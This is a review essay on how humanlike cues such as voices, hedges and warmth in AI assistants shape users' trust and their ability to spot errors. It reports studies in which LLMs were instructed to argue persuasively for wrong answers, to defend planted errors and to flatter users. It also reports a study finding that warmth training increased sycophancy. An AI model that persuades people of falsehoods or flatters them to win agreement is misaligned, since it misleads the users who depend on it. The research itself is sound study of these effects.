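Cue validity is how well a cue predicts that the advice is correct. Suppose Emma is right 80% of the time, and hesitates over 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, it gives 20 hesitantly, of which 12 are wrong, and 80 firmly, of which eight are wrong. The firm answers are 90% reliable and the hesitant ones 40%. A user who would get 70% of questions right alone should therefore accept the firm answers and work out the others. The user would then get 86% right, compared with 80% from accepting everything. This assumes the user does equally well on the questions that make Emma hesitate. Emma's face can't produce this gain, because it looks the same beside right and wrong answers.

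### The expectation model

Carter, Loft and Visser explain the difference with their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model. In this model, a user has some understanding of how well an aid performs in different conditions. The user predicts whether the aid will get each new case right, then compares the prediction with the outcome. The user becomes more confident about predicting the aid if the two match, and otherwise loses confidence and revises that understanding. Over many cases, the user should get better at predicting the aid and at choosing which advice to accept.

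In the model, trust means confidence in these predictions, which is not the usual meaning. A driver who knows that a satnav always fails in tunnels trusts it in this sense even while ignoring it in a tunnel. But users may easily lose trust in an aid that is right 95% of the time if its errors come without warning.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, give equations for a similar process, in which an AI reports its confidence as a percentage. If c is the reported confidence and v is the user's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, then

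log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the user's baseline trust and w is the weight the user gives to the AI's confidence. The user then learns whether the AI was right (g = 1) or wrong (g = 0), and revises both numbers in proportion to the surprise:

change in b = α(g − v)

change in w = α(g − v) · log(c / (1 − c))

where α is the speed of learning, which can differ between b and w and between right and wrong answers. Li and Steyvers estimated that people start with a b of about 0.60 and a w of about 0.69. Such a person expects an AI that reports 80% confidence to be right 83% of the time. If it turns out to be wrong, and α is 0.18 throughout, the person expects the next answer with 80% confidence to be right only 75% of the time.

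Li and Steyvers did not study faces, but in their model a face could only raise or lower b, because it is the same in every round. A higher b makes people more willing to accept every answer, right or wrong, and feedback then pulls b back towards the level that the AI's record supports. A cue can help the user tell right answers from wrong ones only if it varies with the chance of error.

Carter and colleagues make the same prediction in words. They expect that an impressive appearance may raise expectations at first, but that this effect will fade as the aid disappoints users, and that appearance alone will not improve calibration. They also predict that a signal of likely error will help whatever its medium, so a humanlike signal would have no special effect, though people might find it easier to read.

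### A voice that rises when it is wrong

In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter and colleagues tested these predictions by having students identify ships through a simulated submarine periscope. They recruited 98 students and analysed data from 93, excluding three who failed attention checks and two who took more than two hours.

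Each student saw 96 images and judged whether the ship in each was a warship or a merchant vessel and which of eight directions it was heading in. An aid called SAM gave its answers to both questions aloud. It was right about both in half of the images and wrong about one in the other half. Students either accepted SAM's advice or entered their own answer, and immediately found out whether they were right.

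SAM appeared as either a humanoid robot or a camera lens. A separate panel had picked the robot from ten candidates as the one that looked most competent and trustworthy. The study paired each appearance with each of three voices. The first voice was monotone. The second rose in pitch on one fact and fell on the other, at random. The third fell on correct facts and rose, as if asking a question, on a wrong one.

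| | Monotone | Random inflection | Meaningful inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (d′) | 2.06 | 2.16 | 4.54 |
| Confidence in accepted advice, out of 7 | 4.99 | 4.97 | 5.79 |
| Stated trust | 4.55 | 4.90 | 5.39 |

A student who is equally prone to accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice would accept about 85% of right advice and 15% of wrong advice at a d′ of 2.06, and about 99% and 1% at a d′ of 4.54. Appearance made no detectable difference to d′, which averaged 3.06 for the robot and 2.87 for the lens.

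As the model predicts, students with the meaningful voice also improved with practice, from a d′ of 3.16 in the first 16 images to 3.85 in the last 16. Oddly, both figures are lower than the overall d′ of 4.54. This may be because a perfect score makes d′ infinite, so researchers usually replace it with a slightly lower score, and the replacement is lower when there are fewer images.

The results for stated trust don't fully support the abstract's claim of decisive evidence that the meaningful voice did better than both of the others on all the trust measures. The evidence that it did better than the monotone voice was very strong, but the data favoured a difference between the meaningful and random voices by only 1.2 to 1, which is hardly any evidence.

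### Why the effect was so large

The inflection of SAM's meaningful voice always matched whether its advice was right. A student could have ignored the ships, accepted the advice only when the voice fell on both facts, and judged every answer correctly. The students in this group had also learned what the inflections meant and practised until they could tell them apart. The experiment therefore shows that people can follow a perfect warning once they have been taught to recognise it, but not that they would notice an occasional, unreliable note of doubt.

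A real aid could hardly give such a warning, because if it could identify exactly which answers were wrong, it could withhold or correct them. SAM's rising voice effectively corrected some answers, because there were only two types of ship. If the voice rose on "warship", the ship had to be a merchant vessel.

The other students also had good information, because Carter and colleagues told everyone that SAM struggled in haze and even more in fog, especially at long range. SAM was always right in clear conditions, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. It was right for 67% of near ships and 33% of far ones. These figures fit together only if, in haze, SAM was right about every near ship and wrong about every far one. So visibility and distance together predicted SAM's errors as perfectly as the meaningful voice did.

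Students with the monotone voice could in principle have done as well as anyone. Their d′ of 2.06 is close to the 1.9 they would have got by accepting advice in clear conditions, rejecting it in fog and tossing a coin in haze. (They could also look at the ships, so they may not have done it this way.) Carter and colleagues argue that the monotone and random voices didn't help because they gave students no way to predict errors. This is true of the voices, but students could still have predicted errors from the images. According to the model, experience should help people learn when an aid fails, yet 96 rounds of feedback produced no clear improvement in either group. Perhaps the meaningful voice helped because students didn't have to work out the pattern themselves.

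The main experiment provides little evidence about the effects of a humanlike face, because the robot's face apparently didn't make SAM seem more human. Students who saw the robot did not rate SAM as more humanlike than students who saw the lens did. In a follow-up, 17 people who saw both images did rate the robot as much more humanlike, but users of a real aid see only one version.

The random voice is better evidence that seeming human is not enough. Students rated it clearly more humanlike than the monotone voice and about as humanlike as the meaningful one, but it barely changed their discrimination. This comparison supports the model's central claim without relying on the robot's face.

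None of the students had a nonhuman warning, such as a red light that came on when SAM was likely to be wrong, so the experiment can't show that a human tone works better than a light. The model gives no reason to expect a tone to work better, except perhaps that it needs less explanation.

Li and Steyvers' experiment suggests that people can learn when an aid is likely to be wrong from a plain number, without a humanlike signal. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that verdict. The numbers of dots were secretly equal, so people could judge whether the AI was right only from its confidence. After each of 50 rounds, participants found out whether they had judged correctly. With an AI whose average confidence matched its overall accuracy of 50%, people's own accuracy rose from 62% in the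 first ten rounds to 86% in the last ten, although nobody had told them how reliable the percentages were. The tasks are too different for a comparison with SAM's voice.

### Hedges in a language model's answers

There is still little research on how an AI should express certainty. The systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found only three studies. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, an early and unusually careful experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer without looking them up. Some participants had no AI. The others saw AI answers from a fictional search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. Everyone could also search the internet.

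One group saw plain answers. For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The experimenters placed the hedges at random, so unlike SAM's voice, the hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was correct.

The first-person hedges still helped. People who saw them agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw plain answers, and got 72.8% of questions right, compared with 63.9%. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. People with no AI got the most questions right, at 74.2%.

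An uninformative hedge could improve accuracy because the AI was right only half the time and people did better by looking things up. Almost anything that made them follow the AI less therefore helped. The next table gives the share of right and wrong AI answers that people agreed with, from Kim and colleagues' exploratory analysis, and the d′ that these shares imply.

| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ |
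|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (agreement by coincidence) | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.15 |
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered agreement with wrong answers by about eight points and with right answers by three, and hardly changed d′. If people responded the same way to a more accurate AI, hedges placed at random would improve their accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. Above that, they would lose more by doubting right answers than they gained by doubting wrong ones.

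Hedging only the wrong answers would avoid this drawback, but by these figures people would still have agreed with 48% of the wrong answers, whereas SAM's trained listeners accepted about 1%. Kim and colleagues' participants had no reason to believe the hedges meant anything, and they never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't have found out. People may need training or feedback before they rely on a valid cue as much as they should.

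If an aid hedges some answers, people may take the others as guaranteed. One participant wrote that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time". But on average, people who saw hedges on some answers were no more likely to accept unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw hedges.

First-person hedges may have worked better because "I'm not sure" makes it clearer whose knowledge is in doubt. About 21% of people who saw first-person hedges attributed them to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. The experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges worked better because they sounded more human. Neither kind of hedge made the AI seem more human, and the only significant difference between the two was that people were less willing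 to use the AI that said "I".

### When confidence and accuracy don't match

An AI's expressed confidence can be too high or too low and still help users spot its errors. An AI that reports 90% confidence when it is right and 50% when it is wrong is overconfident, but a user who learned to reject anything below 75% would do very well. The AI in another of Li and Steyvers' conditions was overconfident in roughly this way. People accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but 19% by the end, when their accuracy reached 87%. They did as well with an underconfident AI.

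People found it much harder when Li and Steyvers reversed the signal, so that the AI was more confident when it was wrong. Their accuracy began at 42%, worse than chance, and reached only 69%. Towards the end, 44% were still no more than 60% accurate, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. Participants had to learn a negative w in the equations, but many stopped at zero, which means they ignored the AI's confidence.

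All of this learning depended on immediate feedback, which chatbot users seldom get. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without it. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and most versions expressed high or low confidence through a label, a percentage or wording such as "Plant experts agree".

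People rated confident answers at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and unconfident ones at 3.62. They gave right and wrong answers the same two ratings, so an arbitrary sign of confidence raised perceived accuracy as much as being right did. It raised the ratings of both right and wrong answers, and expressing confidence through wording did not have a reliably larger effect than using labels or percentages. The effects of confidence and correctness were both small, perhaps because people only had to rate the answers, not act on them.

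Warren and colleagues then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust fell by 1.4 points on average when it was wrong and rose by about half a point when it was right. The change was less favorable for answers that had expressed high confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error harshly because it breaks an expectation the chatbot itself created, as the expectation model would predict. But people had also trusted the confident versions more beforehand, so their trust had further to fall.

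Knowing the outcome mattered far more than the expressed confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar result by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy they observed had more effect on whether they accepted those answers.

Language models differ in how well their wording matches their accuracy. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models from 2024 answer exam questions in five languages and say how sure they were. GPT-4o was wrong in about 15% of the answers it gave with strong certainty. It was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, so its wording was of some use as a cue to its accuracy. The other two models, both versions of Llama, were about equally accurate however certain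 they sounded, so their tone would have told a user nothing about whether an answer was right.

Rathi and colleagues then showed bilingual people a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look it up. People relied on strongly worded answers about 65% of the time. Rathi and colleagues call this overreliance, but if such answers are right 85% of the time, as GPT-4o's were, whether 65% is too much depends on how much trouble it is to look things up. The differences between languages are more informative. People were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, presumably because Japanese speakers hedge so often that hedging is a weaker sign of uncertainty. How well a hedge warns users can therefore depend on the language.

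Some models may still express uncertainty better in words than in numbers. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to give a number. Researchers are also trying to make humanlike hesitation more informative. One prompt in *MetaFaith* (2025) allows a model to use fillers such as "uh" and "I guess", but only when they match its actual confidence.

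A valid cue helps only if people notice it. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical chatbots, people rated the advice as confident whether its wording was firm or tentative. One of the tentative answers began "It's probably just eye strain", which many people would not take as a sign of doubt. People notice blunter hedges more easily. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's".

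Leaving out expressions of confidence doesn't solve the problem, because people still judge how confident the aid is. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports that people estimated an AI's confidence even though they knew nothing about the sources of its decisions, and that their use of advice was consistent with those estimates. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. People may therefore assume that an aid that never hedges is always confident.

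Signals of doubt can also discourage people from checking. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified its answer, so there was no need to do it again. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested displays that were not humanlike and found that people did fewer web searches and clicked on fewer links when the display marked uncertainty about the relations within an answer. Marking uncertainty about individual words made people agree with the AI more, with no sign that they got better at detecting its errors.

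## Whether conversation keeps users alert to an assistant's errors

Emma's hedges can't help a user who has stopped paying attention. Another defence of humanlike design is that it may keep users attentive, even if its cues carry no information. People may find Emma more pleasant to talk to than a text box, so they keep talking, ask follow-up questions and notice when an answer doesn't make sense. They would then accept fewer of its mistakes, and how much they rely on it would better match how reliable it is.

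This argument holds only if humanlike chatbots are more engaging, engaged users notice or check more errors, and the extra attention improves calibration. Researchers have tested each step, though apparently not all three in one experiment.

### Whether humanlike chatbots are more engaging

In the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, the most humanlike chatbot got people to write only slightly more than the plainest one did (d = 0.25). A randomly chosen user of the humanlike version would write more than a randomly chosen user of the plain one about 57% of the time. (The paper describes the measure as the number of messages in one place and as their average length in another.)

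People may have written more to the humanlike version for reasons other than greater interest. The experimenters had told it to ask friendly follow-up questions, which people tend to answer. It also wrote longer replies than the plain version, without being told to, and this may have encouraged people to write more in return.

Trust didn't rise with engagement. Across the whole sample, people didn't report significantly more trust in the humanlike version. In a game with real stakes, they could send the AI any number of their 100 points, and the AI received triple that number and decided how much to return. People sent almost the same amount to both versions (d = 0.002), and the study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation.

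This is good evidence that the humanlike version didn't make people more willing to depend on the AI's generosity. It is weaker evidence about whether they trusted its advice more, because the experimenters had told participants that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points. Someone could sensibly refuse to give such an AI money and still believe what it says about cooking.

The effects may differ between countries in ways the averages don't show. In Brazil, humanlike versions increased engagement and stated trust, and made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, giving the chatbot a human name and an informal style without added warmth reduced trust and willingness to use it again, compared with the plainest version. These results are tentative. The sample in each country was small, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made 108 comparisons (three humanlike versions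 against the plain one, on six outcomes in six countries), of which about five would be significant by chance.

The conversations were about everyday matters such as food, so users had few errors to catch and little reason to look for them. The experiment shows that a humanlike chatbot can get people to write more, but not that they read its answers more critically.

### Whether engaged users check more

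In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question had four possible answers, and a chatbot's answer appeared beside it. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on the other three. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button to search the web, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

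Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot. The others used a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis and emotional language, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with an offer to explore the topic together. The contrast was modest because participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm, rating its warmth 4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one.

Warmth didn't detectably increase engagement in this experiment. Almost 60% of participants never messaged the chatbot, and those given the warm version were no more likely to message it. The six-country experiment required people to hold a conversation, but participants here had a task to finish and could ignore the chatbot's invitation to chat. Most real questions to an assistant probably come up in situations more like this one.

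The warm chatbot didn't make people check its answers more or less often either, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Whether people checked seemed to depend on habit. On ordinary websites, 82 people looked something up for every question and 63 never did. People were also no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones, so they weren't checking because they sensed an error.

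Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more checked them less, and they conclude that existing trust drives the decision to check. But they measured trust after the task, so the checking may have reduced the trust. Someone who looked up six answers and found three wrong would have good reason to report less trust.

When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed more with the warm version than with the neutral one (p = .030). The odds of agreeing roughly doubled, so someone who would have accepted half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would have accepted about two thirds of the warm one's. Yazan and colleagues suggest that when other sources contradicted the chatbot, its warmth made uncertain people more likely to believe it.

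The paper treats the increase in agreement as specific to wrong answers, because the increase for right answers wasn't significant (p = .057). But the two estimates are almost the same size, with odds ratios of about 2.1 for wrong answers and 1.9 for right ones. If warmth had any effect, it probably made people more likely to agree in general, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even that is uncertain, since the increase across all answers wasn't significant (p = .077), and people with the warm chatbot got about as many questions right as people without it. The estimates also hold stated trust constant, so they leave out any effect the warm chatbot had by raising trust.

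One result gives the engagement argument some support. People were slightly more likely to answer a question correctly when they sent the chatbot more messages about it than they usually did (p = .037). The chatbot could search the web, so follow-up messages may sometimes have led it to the correct answer. People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, perhaps because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which websites disagree.

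A friendlier manner may encourage people to open an assistant's sources, but the evidence for this is poor. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, had 57 people read a short exchange about coffee and heart health, which they advanced by clicking on prewritten messages. The assistant was either friendly, with jokes and emojis, or scientific, with statistics and technical terms. One of its three replies contained an error, and each reply linked to two accurate sources.

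Two thirds of participants opened no sources. People using the friendly version of the assistant didn't click significantly more different links, but they did load source pages more often, counting repeat visits. Four people who loaded pages more than 20 times each could account for much of this difference. The statistical test also assumes that the variance in page visits is about equal to the average, but it was about 16 times as large, so the p-value may be far too small. The effect of the assistant's manner also seemed to depend on how well people understood health information. Those with high health literacy clicked more with the friendly version, and those with low health literacy clicked more with the scientific one, but each of these groups had only about ten people per version. The two versions led to no detectable difference in agreement, accuracy or trust.

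Some of the participants' comments suggest why links go unused. One was satisfied with the assistant "since it also pasted source links, however, I did not double check it". Another used chatbots to get information in one place, and would have gone to Google if they had wanted to visit other pages. If people like chatbots because they save them from looking elsewhere, making a chatbot more appealing seems unlikely to get them to check its sources.

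People can also be very engaged with an assistant while paying little attention to its errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used an LLM to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had supplied the LLM with plausible errors.

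People who kept more of the planted errors in their work tended to go back to the LLM repeatedly, sometimes switching pages three or four times in ten seconds. Those who kept fewer errors often read the article or the trip instructions before turning to the LLM. When ranking items, they read the LLM's answer and then did the rest of the work themselves. Some people paused as if in doubt, asked the LLM, and then accepted its answer.

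These are correlations from small groups of people, and Liu and colleagues didn't vary how humanlike the LLM was. Someone who has already decided to copy the LLM's ranking has to keep going back to it, so the frequent visits may result from overreliance. The researchers had also told the LLM to defend its errors, whereas an ordinary assistant might have corrected some of them when people expressed doubt. Still, the results suggest that attention to the task matters more than attention to the assistant, and Emma's charm might increase attention to the assistant instead.

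### Conversations and one-line hints

Jones and colleagues tested the argument more directly in the third of their four experiments, with 420 undergraduates. They examined whether students who talked to an assistant relied on it more appropriately than students who only saw its answer.

The students first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then received advice on five of these questions. Half discussed each question with an LLM for up to five minutes. The others saw a single line from "the LLM Assistant" saying that one of the answers was correct. For the first four questions, the advice was either always right or always wrong. Some students learned the correct answer after each question, and others never did.

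On the fifth question the advice was always wrong. It was also about the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so following it meant giving up a right answer. This is how often they did so:

| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% | 46 points |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% | −10 points |
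| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% | 19 points |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% | 3 points |

The gap measures how much the assistant's record affected people's reliance on it. In conversation, feedback raised the gap from −10 points to 46 (interaction p < .001). Without feedback, the gap for conversation was not significant, and it did not differ significantly from the gap for hints.

Jones and colleagues found no significant evidence that conversation makes people more sensitive to an assistant's reliability. With feedback, the gap was 46 points for conversation and 19 for hints, but the interaction between the assistant's record and the form of its advice was not significant (p = .57). They also found no significant evidence that feedback mattered more in conversation than with hints (p = .31).

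The gaps differ widely but the test was nonsignificant, largely because it compares odds rather than percentage points. Based on the raw percentages, the odds of following the advice were about 7.6 times higher with a good record in conversation and 5.2 times higher with hints, which are fairly similar increases. In percentage points, the gaps differ by 27, with a margin of error of roughly 22, so the difference would be barely significant. The change in people's confidence, a secondary measure, also gave a barely significant result (p = .049). It is therefore reasonable to think that conversation magnifies the effect of a known record on people's decisions, but this may happen only because conversation is more persuasive to begin with.

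With feedback, the higher rate of persuasion was arguably an improvement. The students who gave in 67% of the time had seen the assistant answer four out of four questions correctly, including two they had confidently got wrong. They were overconfident in general, as 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. They therefore had good reason to follow an adviser with a perfect record, even though the experimenters had arranged for it to be wrong this time. The students who ignored an equally successful hint 75% of the time may have relied on it too little.

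Without feedback, conversation offers no such defence. Students who talked to the assistant gave up a correct answer about 44% of the time, compared with about 17% for those who saw one-line hints, and the assistant's record made no significant difference. If conversation kept people alert to errors, the students who talked to the assistant should have given up correct answers less often than the others.

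### Noticing an error without distrusting the assistant

The four earlier questions give a more favourable picture of conversation. Students who got no feedback accepted the LLM's answer in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. For hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. This gives a d′ of about 0.9 for conversation and slightly below zero for hints, a significant difference (p < .001). Talking to the assistant seems to have helped people tell its right answers from its wrong ones, probably because an argument, unlike a bare answer, contains claims they can question.

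This is the best evidence for the engagement argument, but Jones and colleagues found it in an exploratory analysis, and it has several limits. Some of the credit belongs to the LLM, which occasionally gave up. Across the experiments, LLMs abandoned their assigned position in 8% of conversations when it was false, and in only one of 1,467 when it was true. They gave up more often when the person had disagreed with them from the start. Arguing back can therefore pay off, which is impossible with a hint. But GPT-5, the newer of the two models that the researchers used, never gave up in 702 conversations, so users can't count on this. (The instructions were to persuade, and an ordinary assistant would probably back down more easily, sometimes when it was right.)

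The advantage also depended on people already being confident in their own answers. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 disagreements with an LLM from all four experiments and estimated how much more persuasive it was when right than when wrong. The difference was about 17 percentage points for people who were 90% sure of their own answer and about one point for those who were 50% sure. People mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, and in those cases conversation would do little to help them spot errors.

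Resisting wrong arguments didn't make students more wary of the assistant. Those whose assistant had been wrong four times had rejected much of its advice, but without feedback they were as easy to persuade on the last question as the other students. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

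Their second experiment had already found the same insensitivity when people were unsure of their answers. The 128 students got no feedback, and the assistant always disagreed with them on the last question, which they had little confidence in answering. It persuaded 90% of students if it had been right about all four earlier questions, 88% if it had been right about two, and 89% if none. In the first experiment, which was otherwise the same but told students the correct answers, the figures were 95%, 80% and 61%, so most students still changed their minds after seeing the assistant get all four questions wrong.

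In the second experiment, students' opinions of the assistant reflected its accuracy a little better than their behaviour did. When asked how often it had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the always-right assistant 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0. They had noticed something, but it didn't affect what they did. These students followed an assistant they had some doubts about, whereas in most examples elsewhere of stated trust and behaviour differing, people praise a humanlike aid without following it.

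Longer conversations didn't consistently protect people either. In the second experiment, students who exchanged more messages were slightly harder to persuade (p = .049), but conversation length made no difference in the next two. How much people said they enjoyed thinking hard was a better predictor, though its effect was small. For each standard deviation people scored higher on this scale, the LLM persuaded them about four points less often. Like Liu and colleagues' results, this suggests that how hard people think about the problem matters more than how long they spend with the assistant.

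### Whether the arguments or the manner persuaded people

The hint experiment doesn't isolate humanlike cues. The conversations were more humanlike than a one-line hint, with turns, questions and friendly remarks, but they also contained reasons, calculations and answers to objections. A dry text with the same arguments might have persuaded people just as well. Testing this would require at least two more conditions, one where people read the arguments without a conversation and one where they had the conversation with an assistant without warmth or personality.

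Some evidence suggests that the LLM's manner affected how persuasive it was. When it flattered people in its first message, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, even after Jones and colleagues adjusted for how people had opened the conversation. But they didn't assign flattery at random, so the LLM may have flattered people who already seemed open to its view. GPT-5 was also still very persuasive, though it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

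The fourth experiment provides stronger evidence that a human manner isn't enough. It compared GPT-5 with human advisers, other participants told to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Everyone learned the correct answer after each question. The adviser had been right on either two or all four of the earlier questions. On the last question, it always disagreed with the participant and was right half the time.

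On the last question, the LLM persuaded people 90% of the time after a perfect record and 55% of the time after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded them 51% and 45% of the time, which was not a significant difference. The effect of the record was significantly larger for the LLM (p = .002). If talking to something human made people attend more closely to its reliability, real humans should have produced the larger effect.

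The human advisers' arguments may explain this result. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the LLM's, and the advisers often gave bad reasons for right answers. When defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the LLM. One told a participant that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". If feedback showed that such an adviser had been right, a listener could reasonably put it down to luck.

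Participants weren't told whether their adviser was human, and those with a human adviser couldn't tell (53% guessed it was an AI). Those who thought it was human gave in about as often as those who thought it was an AI (51% and 47%, p = .64). With only 123 people, this comparison could have missed a moderate difference, but there was no sign that seeing an adviser as human made its advice more persuasive.

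Listeners may have been better at telling when the human advisers were wrong. The humans won 65% of disagreements when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, while the LLM won 78% and 63%. Listeners' ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured as d′, was therefore about 0.8 with the humans and 0.4 with the LLM. The difference wasn't significant (p = .27), but it would make sense if people find it hard to argue well for something they believe is false. The human advisers were least successful when they had to defend a wrong answer after giving the right one themselves. An LLM can argue fluently for either side, so a weak argument is less likely to alert its users to an error.

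### When users never learn the right answer

In everyday use, feedback is often missing or hard to interpret. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A job application may fail because of the chatbot's advice, the applicant or the employer. Many questions about history or relationships never get a definite answer.

The second experiment gives a rough idea of what happens to users in this position. Suppose someone is guessing between two answers and so would be right half the time alone. Whenever the assistant disagrees, it changes their mind 89% of the time, whether or not it is right, and whenever it agrees, they keep their answer. If r is the assistant's reliability, then

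final accuracy = 0.055 + 0.89r

This person gets 90% right with an assistant that is right 95% of the time, which is a great improvement. They get 59% right with one that is right 60% of the time, and 32% right with one that is right 30% of the time, which is much worse than guessing. Their accuracy depends almost entirely on the assistant's, because they add hardly any judgment of their own.

This lack of alertness does little harm when the assistant is good. But a user who gets no feedback can't learn which topics the assistant is worse on, and may trust it about drug doses because it was right about spelling.

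People seem to trust an assistant before it has proved itself. In the fourth experiment, participants went with the LLM's answer in 83% of disagreements on the first question, when it had no record. A perfect record raised this only to 90%, which wasn't a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and is lost rather than gained. If so, a humanlike manner can add little to people's reliance on a new assistant, but without feedback nothing reduces that reliance when the assistant is poor.

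These experiments were in some ways a harder test than ordinary use. The LLMs were told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to make things up, nobody paid the students for accuracy, and each student had only five short conversations. Over months of use, people may notice signs of an assistant's reliability that they would miss in an hour. The advice was also deliberately false, and accidental errors might come with weaker arguments. But a fluent accidental error looks much the same to a user who doesn't know the answer.

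One possible remedy is for users to test an assistant on questions whose answers they already know. The experiments without feedback came close to this, because the students felt sure about most of the early questions. It didn't work, but the students were wrong about half of those questions, so they learned little from disagreeing with the assistant. A pharmacist who checks a chatbot against doses in a reference book would get much better evidence, although only about that kind of question. The developer could also show how often the assistant has been right on similar questions, a record that users can't build up themselves.

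In several other experiments on humanlike aids, including Bailey's, people saw the right answer after every question. This feedback gave them an unusually good chance to learn how reliable the aid was, so chatbot users probably adjust less well to an unreliable aid than they did.

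## When making an assistant warmer also makes it less accurate

Crossed designs assume that the experimenter can set an aid's manner and its accuracy separately. Bailey prepared Pixie's answers in advance, so Pixie could be equally enthusiastic whether it was right 90% or 60% of the time. Developers of language models have much less control, because the same parameters produce a model's tone and its answers, and training adjusts them all together. A company that makes Emma friendlier may therefore also change how often Emma is right.

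If making an assistant warmer also makes it less accurate, experiments that hold accuracy constant would miss part of the effect of warmth. They can show whether people accept the same advice more often from a warmer assistant, but not whether the advice has got worse.

### What warmth can tell a user

Warmth that is the same in every answer can't help a user tell which answers are wrong, but it might still be some indication of how good Emma is overall.

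Suppose a user has to choose between a warm assistant and a plain one, knowing nothing else about them. If warm and plain assistants are both right 80% of the time, the user should ignore warmth. If warm ones are right 90% of the time and plain ones 70%, perhaps because the richest companies work hardest on both tone and accuracy, the user should prefer the warm one. If warm ones are right 75% of the time and plain ones 85%, a user who finds warmth reassuring is misled. That user could in principle learn to treat warmth as a warning, but Li and Steyvers' participants found a reversed signal hard to learn even with immediate feedback.

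In most experiments on humanlike aids, researchers deliberately make the aid's humanlike features unrelated to its reliability. In assistants in everyday use, how well warmth indicates reliability depends on how developers produce that warmth.

### Five models trained to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style. According to the study's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, they instructed GPT-4o to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", to offer reassurance and validate feelings, and to leave the facts unchanged. They then retrained five models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Qwen-32b, Mistral-Small and two sizes of Llama) on the rewritten replies. Human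 raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

The original and warm versions answered 500 trivia questions, 500 questions that invite common misconceptions, 500 medical questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

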